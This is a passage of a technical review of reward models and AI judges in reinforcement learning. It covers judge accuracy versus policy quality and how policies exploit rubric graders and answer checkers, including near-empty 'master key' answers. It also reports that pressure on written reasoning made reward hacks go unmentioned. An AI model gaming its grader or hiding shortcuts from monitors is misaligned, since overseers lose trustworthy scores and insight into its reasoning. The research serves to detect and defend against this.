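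PRIME's result is the strongest of the three. PRIME and the outcome-only run each trained for 240 steps, and PRIME stayed ahead in longer runs and in runs with 16 rollouts per prompt instead of four. Each step took 28% longer, but PRIME needed only 40% of the steps, and about half the time, to match the outcome-only run's training reward. The reward model had to be updated throughout training, because one trained in advance and left fixed became steadily less accurate as the policy changed. PRIME uses no step labels, so its advantage comes from spreading the same outcome information more finely over the tokens.

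Step scores should matter more for agents, which may take dozens of actions before the result is scored. According to *The Horizon Gap*, outcome rewards become sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. But labelling steps by completions also gets harder, because each completion requires carrying out the rest of the task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls the method unreliable, and infeasible for complex, long tasks. Recent methods therefore derive step rewards from the policy's own training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the log-ratio formula to whole actions instead of tokens, and learns from comparisons between complete attempts at a task.

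*AttnSR* (2026) scores steps using the policy's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, so it needs no separate reward model or extra rollouts. The steps that attention suggests most influenced the final response receive a bonus if the result beats a running average and a penalty if it does not. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, this beat outcome-only training at every checkpoint with 29.9% fewer interactions with the environment. The gain depended on which steps received the rewards, and accumulating step rewards over time did not alone explain it.

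Whether step or outcome scoring works better may also depend on how hard the problem is. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) compared the two for choosing answers on MATH-500. With 32 candidates, step scoring was 7.7 points better on hard problems and 2.3 points worse on easy ones. This is weak evidence about granularity itself, because the step scores guided a search while the outcome scores only ranked finished answers. But ThinkPRM's advantage over a non-reasoning step scorer was also largest on the harder problems.

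## Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

A more accurate judge does not reliably train a better policy. Two judges with almost identical test scores have trained policies that moved in opposite directions, and in an October 2026 experiment on creative writing, the more accurate kind of judge usually trained the lower-rated policy. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a judge scores the answers or which mistakes it makes, and training also depends on both.

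### The creative-writing experiment

Raychev and colleagues used pairs of stories from LitBench. The stories in each pair were written by two Reddit users for the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to name the better story without reasoning. This model, the gold judge, agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories as training data for smaller judges.

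The smaller judges, or proxies, were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained two kinds at each size. Direct-answer judges learned by imitation to output the gold judge's verdict. Reasoning judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict and learned by GRPO, with a reward for matching the gold verdict.

The policies were Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained by online DPO, which collects new comparisons throughout training, whereas ordinary DPO reuses a fixed set. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the proxy judge compared each pair twice, once in each order. The system dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out and updated the policy on the rest.

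The gold judge compared the policy's stories on a fixed set of prompts every 10 steps for about 460 steps. The researchers converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64% and a 400-point lead means 91%. The researchers paired a 4-billion-parameter judge with every policy size and a 4-billion-parameter policy with every judge size, which gave eight settings for comparing the two kinds of judge.

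### What the gold judge preferred

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct-answer judges at every size on the fixed test of human-written stories, but the policy trained with the direct-answer judge had the higher peak rating in seven of the eight settings. The table shows how many Elo points that policy led by, first comparing the two policies' peaks and then comparing the averages of their five best snapshots.

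| Policy (billions) | Judge (billions) | Lead at peak | 95% interval at peak | Lead, five best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 | −19 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 | 94 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 | 24 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 | 159 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 | 141 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 | 25 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 | 193 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 | 243 |

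The average lead at the peak is 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but all eight come from resampling the recorded comparisons. Each policy was trained once per judge, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

Even among versions of the same judge, a more accurate one did not always train a better policy. The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 training steps, but the version saved at step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the final one.

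Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained by direct-answer judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from about 1,810 to 1,970 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. It ended with a lower gold rating than the 542 given to a policy trained by the same judge model without any judge training.

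Making the judge larger than the policy still helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, direct-answer judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak gold scores of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. Reasoning judges improved less regularly, with a peak of 1,507 at 8 billion and 1,451 at 14 billion. In a simple fit to all 16 runs, doubling the judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 points for direct-answer judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size is associated with a gain of 176 points with direct-answer judges and 119 with reasoning judges. Because the fit has six coefficients and only 16 runs, it describes these results but is a poor basis for predicting others.

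Trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked well before the smaller ones but reached the highest peak. A developer who trains a larger policy against the same judge may therefore need to stop sooner.

### Reasons to doubt the ranking

The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as format. One learned by imitation and the other by GRPO, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the training method.

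The gold judge is also a direct-answer Qwen3 model, and every trained proxy learned from its labels. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from. Direct-answer proxies might then agree with the gold judge because they share its biases. The researchers did not test this.

They did ask a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to compare stories from the peaks of two pairs of runs. It preferred the direct-answer policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons: 17 of 40 where the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and 25 of 40 where they had 14 billion. The gold ratings for those runs imply about 60 wins out of 80. The second judge's verdicts are compatible with no advantage, and hard to reconcile with one as large as the gold judge found. The second judge was another direct-answer Qwen3 model,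 and no human rated the stories.

A policy could also get high ratings for repetitive writing. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the direct-answer policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line. A judge given only two stories for one prompt can't detect that the policy opens nearly every story the same way.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that judges' accuracy on human-written stories did not predict how the gold judge ranked the trained policies, but much weaker evidence that direct-answer judges produce policies that write better.

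### A gold judge that reasons

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse ranking. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. The main reasoning judges learned to imitate its written reasoning before being trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers then used the Qwen3 judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

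The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test, and which way the policies' gold scores moved later in training. An agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Parameters (billions) | Agreement | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 14 | 87.8 | fell |
| Direct answer, with rubrics from the gold judge | 14 | 89.7 | fell |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 4 | 85.1 | fell |
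| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 8 | 86.0 | fell |
| Reasoning, imitation first | 4 | 85.9 | rose |
| Reasoning, imitation first | 8 | 89.3 | rose |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed, and the two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point. Larger direct-answer judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it.

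However, the rising gold scores did not mean better answers. Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from one of the highest-scoring policies and found that it consistently misled the gold judge with the same strategy. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades a popular benchmark. Scores from a gold judge that the policy can fool therefore cannot show which proxy trains better policies.

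The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only by reinforcement learning, which also failed in the other experiment. In both experiments, the proxy judges most like the gold judge did best. Direct-answer proxies did best under a direct-answer gold judge, and proxies that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning did best under a gold judge that reasoned. Sharing the gold judge's blind spots may matter more than whether a proxy reasons, though neither experiment tested this.

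### Accurate but flat scores

A judge can rank every answer correctly and still teach very slowly, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* The reason is that a reward model also has to separate the answers that the policy actually gives. They measure this by the reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy:

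$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose that a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each with probability 0.25, and that two reward models score them as follows.

| Answer | True quality | Flat scorer | Rough scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

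The flat scorer orders all six pairs correctly. The rough scorer gets the order of B and C wrong, so its accuracy is 83%. But its reward variance is 0.0875, 700 times the flat scorer's 0.000125. In the simplest form of policy gradient, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by the gap between its score and the average score. For answer A, this is about 0.004 with the flat scorer and 0.11 with the rough one, so the less accurate scorer pushes the policy towards the best answer 30 times as strongly.

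Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward, proxy or gold, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold thus makes this minimum time ten times longer. Because the variance also depends on the policy, no ranking of reward models can hold for every policy. For example, if a reward model gives a high score to only one excellent answer, a policy that sometimes produces that answer can learn from it, but a policy that practically never does gets almost no guidance.

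They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models on a common scale. They made one of these by compressing the gold reward model's scores without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. The other five were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers, with variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The policy learned more slowly from the perfectly accurate model than from the other five. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Including the compressed model helps to explain the negative correlation. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

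For the first couple of passes, the policy even improved faster when trained on a proxy than on the gold reward model itself, though with longer training the gains from proxies level off sooner and can reverse. A second experiment showed that high variance is not enough. Among publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gains in gold reward.

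The size of this effect depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so in the example answer A would have an advantage of 1.34 with the flat scorer and 1.52 with the rough one. But the division also amplifies noise, and if the flat scorer's score for the same answer varied by 0.02 between readings, much of what GRPO amplified would be noise. Online DPO uses only the verdict on which answer is better, not the size of the gap between their scores, so reward variance does not directly explain the creative-writing result.

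### Some mistakes matter more than others

With online DPO, the effect of a wrong verdict depends on the pair of answers. Raychev and colleagues show that reversing a label changes the gradient of the loss by

$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta_\theta$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is how much more the policy favours the better answer than its reference model does, measured in log-probability. This gradient differs from pair to pair in size and direction. Two judges that are wrong equally often can therefore push the policy in different directions. They can also disagree with themselves on different pairs when the order is swapped, which changes the pairs that reach the update. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for their results but lacked the data to test it.

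Some of a judge's mistakes can even help the policy learn, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Suppose that a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 20% of the time and bad answers otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre one. The policy quickly comes to favour the mediocre answer and can keep giving it for a very long time. A judge that wrongly scored that answer −1 would remove the push towards it.

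In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the policy at the start of training, giving half the reward for meeting either one could lead it to learn only the easy one, while giving a reward only for meeting both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

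Shang and colleagues used this theory to adjust the standard accuracy test. The adjusted test ignores a wrong ranking if every worse answer scores below the policy's current average, because training is unlikely to reinforce those answers. They trained four policies against each of 13 reward models. The adjusted test usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than the standard test did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

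### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that writes out its reasons can also be tested on those reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second of two responses and gave four reasons, including that the first left out the product's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second response too, but o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none of them and praised the layout and emoji.

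Rationale consistency is the share of human reasons that a judge also finds. A language model matches the judge's reasons to the human ones, and each reason can count only once. The best of 19 models scored about 0.4. Training a Qwen3 judge for correct verdicts alone lowered its score from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the training also rewarded human-like reasons, consistency rose to 0.37.

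Wang and colleagues then used each kind of judge to train a 30-billion-parameter policy. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the policy scored 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0% with the other. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%. The judge trained on reasons was also more accurate on standard benchmarks, so better reasons may not explain the whole gain. The misleading outputs described above also scored highly on Arena-Hard, so a higher score there does not guarantee better writing.

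*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 points on any of three benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy improved when trained against Qwen3-14B but collapsed when trained against RRM-32B. On one benchmark, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts were based on the wrong reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's.

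They then measured how often each judge gave the right verdict for the right reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them. Across the judges used to train policies, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policies' average results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. But there were only a handful of judges, most of them built from the same two Qwen3 models, and their accuracies were too similar for accuracy to predict much. The stricter score also did not always predict the better policy. Training the 14-billion-parameter judge for accuracy alone lowered its stricter score on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with it did slightly better, at 59.4 against 59.1.

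### Which test predicts training results best

Accuracy predicts policy quality better when the reward models differ mainly in random noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each in turn as the gold reference for the other nine and measured what share of the achievable gain in gold reward each policy obtained. Accuracy predicted results better for best-of-n than for PPO. This is expected because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

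Wen and colleagues also looked for better ways to measure accuracy. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67. Testing on prompts unlike those used to evaluate the policy tended to weaken the correlation. Taking the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently strengthen it.

The table compares the tests. The figures from Wen et al. and Shang et al. are rank correlations, and the rest are linear correlations.

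| Test of the judge | Source | Correlation with policy results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for best-of-n | Wen and colleagues | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, for PPO | Wen and colleagues | 0.61 |
| Accuracy | Lai and colleagues | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Right verdict for the right reasons | Lai and colleagues | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Reward variance | Razin and colleagues | 0.83 |
| Reward variance and accuracy | Razin and colleagues | 0.94 |
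| Accuracy adjusted for harmless errors | Shang and colleagues | below 0.4 |

For judges that write reasons, checking both the verdict and the reasons is the best way so far to predict how good a policy the judge will train, though the evidence comes from one small experiment. Direct-answer judges and scalar reward models give no reasons to check. For scalar models, the best option is to combine accuracy with reward variance, and measuring that variance requires sampling answers from the policy to be trained.

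A trial run with the actual policy is a more direct test, but it needs people to read the outputs and a gold judge that differs from the proxy. The run must also be long enough to show late changes in the scores. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, probably because the policies had by then found ways to earn high scores.

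## How do policies exploit AI judges, and does a stronger judge stop it?

A policy can exploit an AI judge by getting credit for things its answers don't do. A stronger judge greatly reduces this problem but doesn't end it. A policy can also do everything a rubric lists while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Even a perfect judge wouldn't prevent this, because the flaw is in the rubric.

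*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the most detailed evidence. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained the same policy against a weak judge and a strong one, then used a panel of three frontier models to check the credit each judge gave.

### From a rubric to a reward

The judge marks each criterion $k$ in a prompt's rubric as met ($g_k = 1$) or not met ($g_k = 0$). The weight $w_k$ is positive if the criterion describes something the answer should do and negative if it describes a fault. The reward is

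$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

and always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the rubric for a question about chest pain has a weight of 5 for recommending emergency care, 3 for listing three warning signs and −2 for naming a diagnosis. An answer that recommends emergency care, lists two warning signs and names no diagnosis should earn (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the judge lets two signs pass as three, the answer earns 1.0, and the policy has no reason to learn the third.

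Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO against each judge, once on medical prompts and once on science prompts. To choose the judges, they compared several models' verdicts on single criteria with the majority verdict of the panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). In the table, false acceptances are the percentage of all verdicts in which the model marked a criterion as met and the panel did not.

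| Model | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False acceptances, medicine | False acceptances, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of a judge's strength here. GPT-OSS-20B came within two points of a model six times its size, while about a third of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts were false acceptances. The weak judge is much cheaper to run than the strong one, which is partly why developers still use weak judges.

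### Credit that the whole panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and picked out the newly credited criteria, those that the training judge marked as met now but not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

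Here $N_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40, and the whole panel rejects criteria that make up 26 of that weight, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

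The rate can rise because false credit is growing or because real improvements are becoming rarer, but other measures confirm that the weak judge's scores stopped tracking quality. In medicine, its reward kept rising throughout training, while the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians and grading by GPT-4.1, the medical policy trained against the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The one trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

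Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, since a criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count. The rates for the strong judge could still be too high. On another set of answers, the strong judge agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did, while the weak judge scored about five points lower on macro-F1. The strong judge may have been right to give some of the credit that the panel rejected.

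Larger policies exploited the weak judge just as much as smaller ones. With policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel, however. Each configuration had only one training run, so the experiment can't show how much the results vary between runs.

### Three kinds of mistake

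The four main runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel disagreed. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and described what the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions into three groups. One criterion in the rubrics requires a medical answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The last column shows invented answers that a judge might wrongly accept as meeting this criterion.

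| Mistake | Share of cases | Answer that might get credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass (no mention of dilution) |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The blood becomes more dilute (the judge infers the cause) |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Blood volume changes during pregnancy |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than weaknesses of one model. However, a single model described every case and was told to leave out the subject matter, which may have made the judges' mistakes look more alike than they were.

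Based on the largest group, one simple change to the rubrics would be to split each compound criterion into separate ones, but the researchers did not test how much this would help.

### A warning sign that needs no outside judge

Calling three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. They then measured how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

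$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If a typical token had a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, $\Delta$ would be about −0.22. As the policy learns to write such answers unprompted, $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

The policy writes far better answers when it can see the rubric, so those answers are a useful target. In medicine, even the untrained policy scored 0.75 from the panel with the rubric, about twice the best score that a policy trained against the weak judge reached without it.

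Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, $\Delta$ stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when $\Delta$ peaked would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward at all three policy sizes, while stopping when the judge's own reward peaked would have lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

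Early stopping therefore worked, but it prevented little loss in $\Delta$. It matters somewhat more on HealthBench, where stopping the 7-billion-parameter run at its best point would have closed about a third of its final gap to the strong judge's best result. Switching to the strong judge would have gained more. Because $\Delta$ measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric, it can't measure anything the rubric leaves out.

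### When the rubric is incomplete

The researchers compared the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the original model on 500 prompts to find out whether better rubric scores meant better answers. The panel of three models judged each pair of answers with the rubric and again without it. Leaving out ties, the panel's majority preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 82% without it. On 70% of prompts, the panel's preference reversed, favoring the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it.

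The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the policy's score for including what the rubrics rewarded rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score for avoiding faults slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and the average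 answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the panel's instructions. Without the rubric, the panel had to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of false claims, not the share of claims that were false. The trained policy's longer answers contained more false claims, but the share that were false had almost no correlation with how many of the content criteria an answer met. No human compared the answers. The loss of conciseness is too large to dismiss, but people who want thorough answers might prefer the trained policy more often than the panel did.

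A stronger judge also helped here. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training against the weak judge and by 0.95 after training against the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even the science policy trained against the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original model when the rubric was hidden. The decline was milder on HealthBench prompts, where the panel preferred the original medical model on 57% of the prompts that didn't result in a tie.

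### Answer checkers that accept nonsense

A policy can also exploit an AI judge that only has to compare the policy's answer with a reference. Many judges approve near-empty responses, which *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) calls "master keys". The same judges can beat a rule-based checker on ordinary tests.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues showed how a policy finds such responses by itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with a rule-based checker, either alone or with a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecking the answers the checker rejected. The table shows the best average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

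| Checker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules and a general reasoning model | 57.3 |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning made the model a better checker on a fixed test. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward jumped while GPT-4o's verdicts on the same kind of output became less favourable. The policy had learned to earn reward by submitting a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. On a second maths dataset, using the fine-tuned checker lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 55.5%.

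The researchers then tested a range of checkers on 13 kinds of fake answer. Larger models were generally harder to fool, with exceptions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the fakes on average, while the maths-specialised model of the same size accepted 12.0%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted one type of fake 16.6% of the time, though the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models never accepted it.

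The general reasoning model that worked well as a judge in training accepted 23.6% of fake answers made of empty symbols. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find this flaw. If so, a judge that works well in training with one policy may still fail with a stronger one.

### Judges that are too generous

A lenient judge can encourage guessing even when the policy doesn't try to trick it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a policy either answers a short factual question or says that it doesn't know. An accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.5, so guessing should earn more than admitting ignorance only when the policy is right more than half the time. But one judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. An average guess therefore earned 0.7 to 0.8, and the policies learned to answer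 every question. The researchers also tested stricter versions of the judge, with thresholds raised so that it accepted only 50% or 35% of those answers.

*RANGER* (2026) used rewards from an AI judge to train an agent to find information in a network of linked facts. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the agent did worse than an existing baseline system. A 24-billion-parameter judge produced much better results, but going up to 128 billion added little. The smallest judge gave the highest rewards and the largest gave the lowest, which suggests that the smallest often gave credit for irrelevant results. This generosity may explain why the agent did badly with the smallest judge. Another AI judge graded the final answers, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison with known correct answers would be.

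*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids the problem of unreliable gold references by using tasks where a program can calculate the true reward of every rollout. In every replication, training against an over-generous verifier led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. A second generous verifier with a different design reduced true reward even more. Unreliable gold references are therefore unlikely to fully explain the harm seen in other experiments.

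Training on a judge's criteria doesn't always lead to exploitation. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used a rubric based on expert knowledge to train a retrieval system, then checked the resulting answers with two judges not used in training. When the system retrieved three items, adding the rubric to the reward raised one judge's score from 0.637 to 0.648 and a separate measure of answer quality from 0.743 to 0.755. The gains were small, but all three measures improved with every rubric weight, whether the system retrieved three or ten items.

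### Defending a fixed judge

Developers can retrain a judge as the policy improves, but some defences work without doing so. They mainly target systematic errors, not random ones.

One option is to make the judge more robust before training the policy. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* introduces Master-RMs, judges retrained to withstand the near-empty responses that the paper uses to fool other judges. The 32-billion-parameter version was also 95.2% accurate on one public benchmark and 86.8% on another, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. But retraining can also make a judge easier to fool. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their checker for accuracy, misleading opening phrases fooled it 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%.

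They had more success with a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives its verdict directly, without written reasoning that a fake answer could steer. Throughout training, the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 was still rising at the end. This verifier only had to compare answers with a reference, and may not do as well on open-ended tasks. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes another goal, that a judge's scores should match how often responses are correct, even as the policy changes. For example, about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 should be correct.

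Ensembles can catch mistakes that one verifier makes and others don't, as Coste and colleagues found when they used the lowest of five scores. A similar rule for rubrics would give credit only when several judges agree that an answer meets a criterion. If three judges each wrongly accept an unmet criterion 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three accept it 0.1% of the time. If they share the same flaw, all three still accept it 10% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only to evaluate policies, so they did not test such a rule. Their two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but may not have made them on the same criteria.

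None of these defences fills gaps in the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that updating rubrics during training and adding criteria that forbid particular faults can reduce exploitation, but does not say by how much. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the same changes, or giving such criteria more weight, but leave the experiments to future work.

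### Training on the written reasoning

Developers can also look for exploitation by reading a policy's written reasoning, which sometimes mentions the shortcut it takes. Training that rewards or penalises the reasoning itself can make shortcuts harder to detect. Google estimated the size of this effect by analysing an existing training run.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

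This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

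## How much verifier error can reinforcement learning tolerate?

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of random verifier error. Some policies lose less than four points of accuracy when the rewards on 40% of the training questions are reversed. Errors that depend on an answer's content are more dangerous and can make a policy collapse even if they are rare at the start of training. On hard problems, even a small false positive rate can mean that most of the rewarded answers are wrong.

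### A model of random errors

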